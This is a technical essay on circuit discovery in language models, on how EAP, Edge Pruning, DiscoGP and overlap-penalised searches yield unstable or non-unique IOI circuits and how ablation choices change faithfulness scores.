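Estimating edge scores from gradients is faster than patching each edge exactly. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients, give the scores for every edge. Exact patching takes two runs per edge per prompt, or about 65,000 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small.

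The approximation fails when the response is far from constant. Conmy and colleagues give a formula for an OR gate as a neural network might compute it:

$$Y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A - B),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On the clean input, $A = B = 1$, so the expression inside the ReLU is −1. A small change in $A$ or $B$ leaves it negative, and the output doesn't move. Both gradients are zero, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero and can lose the whole pathway. Conmy and colleagues saw this happen in their toy transformer with an older gradient method, which found neither input of the OR gate.

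*EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. In the OR network, $A$ and $B$ move together from 1 to 0. The gradient is 0 while both are above 0.5 and 1 once they are below it, so the average is 0.5. Each edge changes by −1, so its score is −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, which equals the change in the output when both inputs are corrupted.

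EAP-IG thus treats the two copies equally, whereas ACDC keeps one and drops the other. If $k$ is large enough, both stay in the circuit. If only one fits, the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the edges in the list. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but many edges may have nearly equal scores, and then a slightly different set of prompts can change which of them are kept.

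### Changing the prompts

Chen and colleagues tested EAP by changing only the names in the IOI prompts. Replacing John and Mary with Alice and Bob leaves the task the same, so they argue that a method that finds the unique circuit should return it again. EAP returned different circuits, and the overlap between them fell as $k$ increased.

Chance would produce the opposite trend, since two random sets of $k$ edges out of $N$ have an expected overlap of about $k/(2N-k)$, which grows with $k$. The few strongest edges probably stand out whichever names are used, while the weaker ones have similar scores, so their ranking changes easily.

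The EAP circuits also did much worse at IOI than ACDC circuits of the same size. Some of the variation may therefore come from bad estimates, so we can't treat every EAP circuit as a rival explanation. We also shouldn't expect identical scores for every pair of names, because the gradients depend on the names' embeddings. It matters more whether the circuit becomes stable when researchers average over many names.

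Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this kind of variation systematically in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Each edge has a true average effect over all prompts the task allows, and the researcher estimates it from a sample of those prompts.

They searched for circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of the larger, newer Llama-3.2-1B. To measure the effect of sampling, they used the *bootstrap*, which builds a new dataset of the same size by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They made 100 such datasets and reran the whole search on each. In other experiments they paraphrased the prompts, changed how strongly they corrupted them, took medians instead of means, or switched between EAP and versions of EAP-IG.

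For IOI in GPT-2 small, they also computed the exact effect of every edge on every prompt, and even these effects varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The fast approximations added further error, and selecting the edges turned modest differences in scores into large differences between circuits. They found highly unstable circuits with every extraction method and for nearly every kind of change. When they varied several settings at once on Greater-Than, no method was consistently more stable than the others.

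The same search can return different circuits on different samples of prompts because the selection step turns continuous scores into a yes or no for each edge. A small change in the estimated effects can therefore change which edges are selected. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.11, and the circuit has room for one of them. If each effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors for the two edges are independent, the weaker edge will rank first in about 36% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to about 0.02%.

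More data would not help if both effects were exactly 0.10. Variation between prompts is also not always noise. An edge might carry information only when the repeated name comes first in the sentence, so that it has a large effect on half the prompts and none on the rest. The average would then describe neither half. It could be unstable even if each type of prompt had its own stable circuit.

### Learning which edges to keep

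*Edge Pruning*, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the search as an optimisation problem. It gives each edge a mask $z$, a number between 0 and 1. The edge carries its clean activation when $z$ is 1, its corrupted activation when $z$ is 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, without changing the model's weights, so that the circuit's output stays close to a target while most masks go to 0.

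A mask that had to be exactly 0 or 1 would have no useful gradient, so Edge Pruning draws it at random from a distribution that training can adjust:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(r-l)+l)\big).$$

$u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how sharply the masks separate. The range from $l$ to $r$ extends slightly beyond 0 and 1, so clipping values to between 0 and 1 makes many masks exactly 0 or 1. Training changes $\alpha$, and a higher $\alpha$ makes the edge more likely to stay. Both the starting values of $\alpha$ and the draws of $u$ depend on a random seed.

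Applying plain masks $z_A$ and $z_B$ to the OR formula shows why the seed matters. With clean inputs of 1 and corrupted inputs of 0, the output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - z_A - z_B)$, which is correct whenever $z_A + z_B$ is at least 1. If the penalty is the same for each unit of mask, every point on the line $z_A + z_B = 1$ is equally good. When the masks have to be 0 or 1, the solutions with the lowest penalty are $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, and the starting point and the random draws determine which one the search returns. So a joint search over all the edges removes the dependence on order, but $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ remain tied.

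Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with different seeds and two objectives. The original objective minimises the KL divergence from the full model, and the other minimises a cross-entropy loss on the task alone.

| | KL objective | Task-only loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest overlap between two circuits | 0.34 | 0.064 |
| Edges found in every run | 226 | 35 |
| Average edges per circuit | 499 | 320 |
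| Average accuracy | 96.95% | 98.65% |

Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but random circuits of these sizes would have overlaps of only about 0.008 and 0.005, which is too little to explain this gap. On the Python documentation task, the lowest overlap also fell, from 0.344 to 0.109, while accuracy rose from 88.25% to 99.75%.

The KL objective is stricter because it compares the probabilities of every possible next word. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "him" 0.3 and "John" 0.1. A circuit that gives these words probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 still ranks "Mary" above "John", but its KL divergence from the model is 0.36. Under the KL objective, the circuit needs more edges to restore the probability of "him". A loss that only rewards the right name would be lower for this circuit than for one that copied the model exactly.

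A task-only search can therefore drop edges that support other words, as well as edges that suppress the right answer. More combinations of edges then pass, and searches with different seeds find different ones. This is also why these circuits are smaller and get more prompts right.

Chen and colleagues think the higher overlap under the KL objective only looks like stability, because it comes from edges that match the rest of the output rather than perform the task. But someone who wants to explain what the model does, including how confident it is, has good reason to count those edges. The two objectives measure different things, and neither produced a unique circuit, since even an overlap of 0.34 means that the two circuits shared only about a third of their combined edges.

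They found similar variation with DiscoGP, the method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. DiscoGP also learns masks, but it looks for standalone circuits. Two IOI circuits from different seeds both reached 100% accuracy but overlapped by only 18.5%. Across 20 seeds, the circuits averaged 987 edges, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. The overlap fell much further when the researchers penalised it.

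The 18.5% and the 20 edges are consistent because they measure different things. As with the ten redundant pairs, two circuits can share a fair number of edges while twenty circuits share almost none. The number of edges common to all runs cannot rise as researchers add runs, so it means little without the number of runs.

### Noise, settings and ties

These experiments mix three sources of variation. *Sampling noise* comes from using a limited set of prompts. *Arbitrary settings* include the visiting order and the threshold. A *true tie* occurs when several circuits meet the same standard equally well.

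Identifiability fails only when different circuits are truly tied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction between estimation error, which covers variation across seeds, datasets and hyperparameters, and non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. Standard statistics can deal with much of the estimation error. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because a tie also makes a search sensitive to seeds and settings, which then determine which of the tied circuits it returns.

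Sampling noise should shrink as the number of prompts grows. Changing the metric, threshold or ablation changes what counts as a good circuit, so the results may differ because the searches used different criteria. Changing the head order or random seed changes only how the search proceeds. If runs that differ only in these settings produce equally good circuits, the criterion doesn't favor either one. If one circuit is worse, that search may only have failed to find a better one.

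To find out whether two circuits are equally good or one is worse, researchers can score both on the same new prompts, with the same metric and ablation. Average accuracy over many runs is not enough, because it can hide a few failures. DiscoGP comes closest to passing this check on IOI, where the worst of the 20 circuits still had an accuracy of 99.7%. Those circuits are effectively tied on accuracy, though they may differ in KL divergence. On one of the grammar tasks, the worst circuit reached only 84%, so the circuits for that task differ partly in quality.

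Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely bootstrap their data and report how stable their circuits are. This would expose a circuit that depends on the particular sample. But a tie between equally good circuits need not produce any variance, although they describe high variance as the statistical sign of non-identifiability. In the OR network with a clean value of 1, ACDC returns $\{B\}$ every time if it always tests $A$ first. A hundred bootstrap datasets would all give $\{B\}$, even though $\{A\}$ is just as good. A stable result can therefore mean either that the circuit is unique or that the search always breaks the tie the same way.

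The source of the variation also affects how to combine several runs. If the runs differ because of noise, it makes sense to keep only the edges that most of them select. If they differ because of redundant copies, each copy may appear in about half the runs, so chance determines whether a majority vote keeps it. In the OR network, the circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ share no edges, but their union, $\{A, B\}$, describes the whole network. In GPT-2, the union would include the redundant edges, but also every edge that any run selected by chance.

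## How much does a faithfulness score depend on the way the rest of the model is disabled?

To tell whether two circuits are equally good, researchers have to score them the same way. The usual score is faithfulness, and Miller and colleagues studied how much it depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. They kept published circuits unchanged and varied only the test.

### Six choices in one test

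They describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

1. *Granularity*: what counts as a component. Most studies use attention heads and MLP blocks, but some use whole layers or single neurons.
2. *Component type*: whether to ablate nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output.
3. *Replacement value*: zero, a mean, the value from another prompt, or the value the component takes after the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings.
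4. *Token positions*: whether the circuit covers every position in the prompt or only certain ones.
5. *Direction*: whether to start from a clean run and destroy information, or from a corrupted run and restore it.
6. *Set*: whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

The last two choices combine into four different tests:

| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right |
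|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model succeeds |
| Clean | Corrupt everything else | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The model still fails |

The second and third tests both check whether the circuit is enough for the task, but the second is more lenient. In the second test, the experimenter restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run, so clean information can travel onward through any connection, including edges outside the circuit. In the third, the experimenter corrupts every other edge in a clean run, so clean information can travel only along the circuit's edges.

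Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. Even ACDC and the original Greater-Than study, which agree on five of them, differ in whether they ablate edges or paths. So a higher score in one of these studies doesn't show that its circuit is better than another study's.

### The 87% for IOI

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's mean. The circuit also specifies which heads read from which, but this node ablation doesn't test that, because it leaves every connection between two of the circuit's heads intact, whether or not the circuit includes it.

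When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of the nodes, the average recovery rose to nearly 150%. This is a worse result, because a faithful circuit should match the model's logit difference. The circuit fell 13% short of it in the node test and exceeded it by about 50% in the edge test. The edge test at the specified token positions also best represents Wang and colleagues' claim.

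Ablating at every token position, rather than following the positions that the circuit specifies, gave consistently lower recovery. Resample ablation also gave consistently lower recovery than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

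Recovery also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues computed the mean over more prompts, and they needed only about four to reproduce the 87%. They suspect an oversight in the code, which seems to divide the requested number of prompts among the 15 sentence templates. They attribute the trend to traces of particular names, which remain in a mean over a few prompts and push the model toward particular wrong answers. A mean over one prompt is the same as resample ablation, so the effect of the dataset's size and the gap between mean and resample ablation may have the same cause.

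### How a circuit can recover more than 100%

A circuit can recover more than 100% when it leaves out parts of the model that push against the right answer. In the IOI edge test, removing the connections outside the circuit raises the logit difference, so on balance those connections must reduce it.

Very high percentages can also come from the arithmetic. Let $F(x)$ be the circuit's logit difference on prompt $x$ and $M(x)$ the full model's. There are two ways to average the recovery over prompts:

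$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(x)}{M(x)}\right].$$

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first formula gives $4/4.1$, or 98%. The second averages the ratios for the two prompts, 75% and 1,000%, and gives 538%.

Wang and colleagues used the first formula. Miller and colleagues consider the second more natural, and it gives a substantially higher score for the IOI circuit. But a few prompts on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate the second formula's score. With the first formula, failures on different prompts can cancel out, as in the example, where the circuit scores almost perfectly even though it is wrong on both prompts.

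The average hides wide variation between prompts. Some had a recovery above 10,000%, and few were close to 100%. Small denominators probably explain the most extreme values, but they can't explain all of the variation. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model, using KL divergence, which doesn't divide by the model's logit difference. They found that the IOI and docstring circuits diverge from the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

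### Python documentation and sports players

Researchers found a circuit by hand for the Python documentation task, known as the docstring task, and tested it with resample ablation of nodes. The circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%.

The agreement between the circuit and the full model depends on the test. Miller and colleagues report a much lower score when they resampled edges instead of nodes, and a much higher one when they replaced the values of those edges with means. The circuit also specifies token positions, which the original test had ignored. When they restricted the circuit to those positions, the score fell sharply, which suggests that the model does part of the task at positions the circuit leaves out.

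The third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Guessing among the three sports gives 33% accuracy. The circuit could identify the right sport with mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero with resample ablation.

Mean ablation of the whole model leaves it with no information about the athlete, so it gets about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. With resample ablation it gets none right, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and so gives the model misleading information. A circuit tested with resample ablation has to outweigh that information as well as supply the right answer.

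Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original study, which only aimed to find where the model recalls the fact. When they ablated the circuit itself, performance collapsed under both mean and resample ablation. So the claim that these components are necessary holds under either method, but a claim that they are sufficient would not.

### What each replacement value removes

An example shows why the replacement value matters so much. Suppose a head in GPT-2 outputs 0 unless the next word should be a name. If it should, the head outputs 5, plus 2 if John is the repeated name or minus 2 if Mary is. The clean prompt repeats John, so the head outputs 7.

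| Replacement | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes everything |
| Mean over ordinary text, where one position in fifty calls for a name | 0.1 | Removes nearly everything |
| Mean over IOI prompts, with each name repeated equally often | 5 | Removes which name is repeated |
| Value from a prompt with three different names | 5 | Removes which name is repeated |
| Value from a prompt that repeats Mary | 3 | Indicates the wrong name |

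Under zero ablation, a circuit has to include the components that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation over IOI prompts preserves this information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Resample ablation preserves whatever the original and corrupted prompts have in common, so what the circuit has to compute depends on how the researcher wrote the corrupted prompt.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone also chooses an ablation and a metric. In the comments on their blog post, one reader pointed out that "mean ablation" is incomplete without a specified dataset, because a mean over web text should work about as well as zero ablation. Another argued that every sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, and that reproducing a behaviour from scratch calls for zero ablation.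 Miller and colleagues agreed with both.

Circuits found by searches with different ablations are not necessarily rival explanations. ACDC's IOI circuits are about six times as large under zero ablation as under resample ablation, but at least some of the extra edges may be needed only under zero ablation.

Choosing between the mean and resampling is harder when both use the same set of prompts. A reader suggested that each approximates, with less compute, running the model with every possible replacement and averaging the outputs. The results can differ because later components are not linear. For example, suppose a later component computes $\text{ReLU}(y - 5)$ from the head's output $y$, which is 7 or 3 equally often. Using the mean, $y = 5$, gives 0, while resampling and then averaging gives $(2 + 0)/2 = 1$. The mean gives the later component a value that the head never produces on an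 IOI prompt, but any single resample pushes the model toward one particular answer.

### Two correct circuits for one known program

Miller and colleagues tested their argument on networks whose workings they knew in advance. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "yxzxw", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

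The attention head that does this needs the position of each letter, which it reads directly from the input. These positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces them with identical copies. The edge from the input to the head then looks unnecessary, and the correct circuit under resample ablation leaves it out. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the model fails without the edge and the correct circuit includes it.

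Conmy and colleagues had used this model, and another that reverses a sequence, to test ACDC and two other search methods. They defined the correct circuits by zero ablation, but the searches used or approximated resample ablation, and no method fully recovered the circuits. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits by resample ablation and adapted the other two methods to ablate edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the correct circuits perfectly. We can't tell how much each change helped the two adapted methods. But ACDC already ablated edges, so its earlier errors came from the mismatch between zero and resample ablation.

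This matters when researchers grade a search method by comparing its circuits with published ones. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit with mean ablation, while ACDC uses resample ablation. Some of the disagreement between the two circuits may therefore come from the difference in ablation rather than a failure of ACDC's search.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one replacement value is better founded than the others. They want to know how well the model could do the task without a given component, and they distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. *Deletion* removes information that later components need. *Spoofing* adds misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. They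 argue that a measure of the component's importance should count only the harm from deletion.

A replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt deletes everything the component knew about that prompt. Zero, the mean, and a value from a randomly chosen prompt all have this property. If one of them does more damage than another, the additional damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore use the constant that does the least damage:

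$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big],$$

where $M_a$ is the model with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its predictions are from the full model's. They call this *optimal ablation*, and find $a^*$ by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

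Li and Janson compared the methods on single attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as replacing the component's output with its value from a random IOI prompt. By their reasoning, most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing.

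Most circuit studies use paired corrupted prompts, each written to match a particular clean prompt. These cause less spoofing because they share most of the clean prompt's words. For the median component, optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as the paired prompts. The two methods' rankings of the components had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation's advantage over paired prompts was larger for whole circuits. The best 1,000-edge IOI circuits under optimal ablation had a KL divergence from the model 32% lower than the best under paired prompts and 62% lower than the best under mean ablation.

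The choice of ablation method also changed how good the hand-found IOI circuit looked. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had an error only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's. Under the other methods, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer edges and an error 84% to 85% lower. They take this as support for optimal ablation, reasoning that researchers who studied the model closely had probably found the important components. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because the hand-found circuit may be missing something.

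Optimal ablation would standardise the test but not make circuits unique. Any circuit that stays within a given error limit under zero or mean ablation also does so under optimal ablation, because the best constants do no more damage. Switching to optimal ablation at the same limit can therefore add acceptable circuits but not remove any. In the network with two copies feeding an OR, the best constant for an ablated copy is 0, so $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ both remain perfect. Resampling from the opposite input would exclude them. Spoofing makes one component's importance harder to measure, but here it also shows that the other copy can change the output.

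Optimal ablation also tests something different from zero ablation. Its constants are fitted to the task, so they can give the circuit the information that a name should come next. A circuit that passes may still lack the components that compute that information.

### Keeping the selected edges or every outgoing edge

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how much it matters whether a circuit is tested by nodes or by edges, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In an *edge-level* test, only the edges in the circuit carry clean activations. In a *source-level* test, all of a component's outgoing edges carry clean activations if at least one of them is in the circuit. According to the paper, most circuit studies test at the level of components or sources.

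A source-level test can leave many edges intact that the circuit doesn't include. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, counting the three inputs of each later head separately. If a circuit includes only one of them, the test also leaves the other 408 intact.

The task was to copy a word. The model read a random five-word sequence followed by another word, then ten unrelated words, then the five-word sequence again. It had to predict the word that followed the sequence the first time. The researchers used ACDC to find circuits for five sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were. They then tested the edges that the circuits for all five sets shared.

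| Pythia model | Shared edges only | All outgoing edges of the same components | Whole circuit, edge-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 29.5% | 51.3% | 41.7% |
| 160M | 61.8% | 95.4% | 92.2% |
| 410M | 51.4% | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| 1B | 41.7% | 99.1% | 93.1% |
| 1.4B | 12.4% | 97.4% | 87.9% |

With the shared edges alone, the largest model predicts the right word on 12.4% of prompts. Its score on the source-level test is 85 percentage points higher, so someone who saw only that score would conclude that the shared edges do nearly the whole task.

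The 85 points apply to the shared edges, which are an incomplete circuit. The whole circuits in the same model average 87.9% at the edge level, so a source-level test could add at most about 12 points. The inflation is therefore largest for circuits that lack most of the edges they need, which are the ones a test should expose.

The edge test gave a higher score than the node test on IOI, but it gives a lower one on the copying task. In both cases, keeping the additional edges brings the result closer to the full model's. On IOI these edges reduce a logit difference that is too large, and on the copying task they raise accuracy that is too low.

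A source-level test gives the same score to any two circuits with the same source components, because its result depends only on which components have an outgoing edge in the circuit. For example, a first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, and keeping any one or more of them gives the same result. The test therefore can't support a claim about which edges the model uses for a task.

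### Larger models

The replacement value also makes a large difference in the Pythia models. Under resample ablation, the copying circuits in the three largest models had an average accuracy of 88% to 96%. Under zero ablation, their edge-level accuracy was at most 0.5%. Under mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models. ACDC had found these circuits with resample ablation, which does not require a circuit to include edges that carry only constant information.

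*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports similar failures in newer models. Its method trains a model further so that a task depends on fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuit by replacing the values of all other edges with values from corrupted prompts. With mean ablation instead, small docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored zero, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits in models without the additional training were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of edges was ablated, and those that worked under several ablations generally kept most of the graph. This suggests that the choice of ablation matters more when more of the model is ablated, and therefore matters most for the small circuits that researchers prefer.

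A high faithfulness score under one kind of ablation may be misleading. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads in Llama models with one and three billion parameters, and found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In the larger model, a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" had high faithfulness under zero ablation, but removing its heads did much less damage than removing the circuit's heads. The paper suggests that zero ablation may have removed other heads that were interfering with the task, or that the model had redundant heads.

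*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found a similar problem with activation patching. Its models have most of their weights set to zero, which makes their circuits easier to read. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying as explanations. Mean ablation gave much more complete circuits. We would expect this if patching lets a circuit omit whatever the two prompts have in common.

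Some conclusions hold under different ablations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. They found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks recur across examples of a task but are not specific to it, since removing another task's circuit does about as much damage. They used zero ablation and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

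Their design probably makes this agreement easier to achieve. They ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, so they disturb far fewer components than a faithfulness test does. They also compare the damage with the damage from ablating another task's circuit or a random set of components of the same size and type. Zeroing any part of a model does some harm, and much of that harm should cancel out in the comparison.

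## Can circuits with almost no edges in common do the same task?

When Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP on IOI with two random seeds, the circuits overlapped by 18.5%. They then asked how far the overlap could fall if the search tried to avoid edges it had already used. They again looked for standalone circuits in GPT-2 small and scored them by accuracy.

### Penalising reused edges

DiscoGP gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. At each training step the search keeps the edge with probability $\sigma(l_e)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and gradient descent adjusts all the $l_e$ together. The method of Chen and colleagues, *Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion*, adds a fourth term to DiscoGP's objective:

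$$\text{total loss} = \text{fidelity} + \lambda_s \cdot \text{sparsity} + \lambda_c \cdot \text{completeness} + \lambda_o \cdot \text{overlap}.$$

The first three terms come from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the DiscoGP paper.

- *Fidelity* is low when the circuit gives a high probability to the answer that the full model gives.
- *Sparsity* is the average of $\sigma(l_e)$ over all edges, which is the share of edges the search expects to keep.
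- *Completeness* looks at the edges outside the circuit. It is lowest when the model, running on those edges alone, gives every candidate answer the same probability.
- *Overlap* adds up $\sigma(l_e)$ over $R$, the edges of a circuit found earlier, and divides by the number of edges in the whole graph:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. The sparsity and overlap terms have the same form, so their penalties add for each edge. Including an unused edge adds a penalty of $\lambda_s$, while including one already used adds $\lambda_s + \lambda_o$. The search may still reuse an edge if doing so improves the other terms enough.

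On IOI, this search produced a circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both chose the right name on every test prompt. Of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of the circuits, only 96 (4.1%) appear in both. The overlap is highest in the early layers, and the circuits share very few edges after that.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on several grammar tasks and on the Python documentation task. In each task, the model has to give one continuation a higher probability than another.

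| Task | Right and wrong continuation | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap from seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mary / John | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| "Margaret is describing" | herself / himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| "Ruth wasn't discussing" | herself / themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| "This woman sees these" | eyes / eye | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
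| Python documentation | right / wrong variable name | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

The edge overlap between paired circuits was 5.1% to 7.5% on three variants of the "these eyes" task and a mixture of the grammar tasks. In each pair for the grammar tasks, one circuit was less accurate than the other, by up to 6.7 points. Only the two IOI circuits had exactly the same accuracy.

The 4.1% overlap is probably also the lowest found rather than a typical one. In a separate series of 20 penalised IOI searches, the first two circuits share 213 edges, an overlap of 12.9%.

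The same series gave weaker results on Pythia-160M. The IOI circuits in that model had about 2,200 edges each, more than twice as many as in GPT-2, and averaged 79.6% accuracy. Only 39 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, compared with 50 when the search had no penalty.

### How small is 4%?

Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to what chance would give. They don't show the calculation, but their edge counts are enough to do it. If we pick 1,158 and 1,289 edges at random from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, the expected number in common is

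$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32491} \approx 46,$$

an overlap of about 1.9%. The real circuits share twice that. The standard deviation is about 6.5 edges, so 96 is far outside the range of luck, even though the search was paying a penalty for every shared edge.

The overlap among circuits from the 20 penalised searches is much further from chance. All 20 circuits share eleven edges, whereas three random circuits of this size would share about one, and 20 would share none. Those eleven edges reach an accuracy above 90% on the task when everything else is set to zero.

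Outside this common core, the searches also draw repeatedly on a limited pool of edges and combine them differently. Together, the 20 circuits use 7,382 different edges, about a quarter of the graph, while 20 random circuits of the same average size would use about 14,300. Of the edges in the last circuit found, 83% had already appeared in at least one of the other 19, compared with 90% without the penalty. (These percentages also come from the published edge counts, not from the paper's own analysis.)

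The two IOI circuits overlap much more in components than in edges, sharing 64.2% of the components that either one uses. Most of this overlap follows from the circuits' size, since each uses around 70% of all components and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the circuits run the same mechanism with different wiring. Circuits for different tasks can also share many components. Using EAP-IG on Gemma-2 models, Li and Subramani found overlaps of 62% to 100% between such circuits at the level of whole heads and MLP blocks, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical at that level.

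Edge overlap isn't a reliable sign of a shared task either. Yu and colleagues found overlaps of 15% to 18% between DiscoGP circuits for different grammar tasks, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" and choosing "eyes" over "eye". For the grammar tasks in the table, Chen and colleagues found overlaps of 21% to 23% between circuits from two seeds on the *same* task, which is only slightly more. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different settings. Still, the penalised circuits for one task overlap less than ordinary circuits for two different tasks, and it would be odd to conclude that the circuits for one task are less related.

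### Removing one circuit while the other is still there

If GPT-2 had two separate mechanisms for IOI, removing one should leave the other working. In the network that combines two copies with an OR, for example, removing either copy leaves the output intact.

The model fails at the task when either circuit is removed. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit leaves 31,333 edges in place, including 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the other circuit, but the model then picks the right name on only 46.2% of prompts, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the 1,289-edge circuit instead lowers accuracy to 45.8%.

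This has two possible explanations. The 96 shared edges may include some that both circuits depend on, in which case the circuits are not independent. Or the 1,289-edge circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off, because other edges would otherwise outweigh its effect. In that case it can do the task in isolation but may contribute little in the intact model.

The training objective encourages this result. Its completeness term rewards choosing edges whose removal stops the model from doing the task, so the search can select an edge because the model malfunctions without it, whether or not that edge carries information about names. Chen and colleagues treat low scores after removal as evidence for their circuits, as the usual completeness test does, but two circuits that both pass this test can't be two working copies of one mechanism.

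Chen and colleagues contrast their circuits with the backup name movers, which take over only after the experimenter disables the main name movers. They argue that their circuits are all present and active during normal operation. The components certainly are, but the standalone test sets about 96% of the edges to zero. It therefore doesn't measure normal operation, and the components may behave differently in the test than in the intact model. The smallest circuit is a good place to check this because it has only three edges.

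### The three-edge circuit

Starting from the eleven common edges, Chen and colleagues tried every smaller combination and found a chain of three that chooses the right name on 86.7% of prompts:

1. from the input embedding to MLP 0, the first MLP block;
2. from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7, which is head 7 in layer 10 (GPT-2's layers and heads are numbered from zero);
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

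An attention head's query and key inputs determine which tokens it attends to, and its value input determines what information it takes from them. This circuit includes only the value input.

The three edges belong to the common core, so all 20 penalised circuits contain them. When Chen and colleagues deleted them from those circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they banned all three from the search, DiscoGP could not find an IOI circuit above 80% accuracy. Circuits with very different edge lists therefore seem to rely on the same short route. The deletion is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the edge into MLP 0 probably serves many other edges in each circuit, and losing it could disable the circuit whatever mechanism it uses.

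Chen and colleagues reject the idea that these edges are an essential core, and offer two arguments. The first comes from deleting them from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 to value input of head 10.7 | 99.9% |
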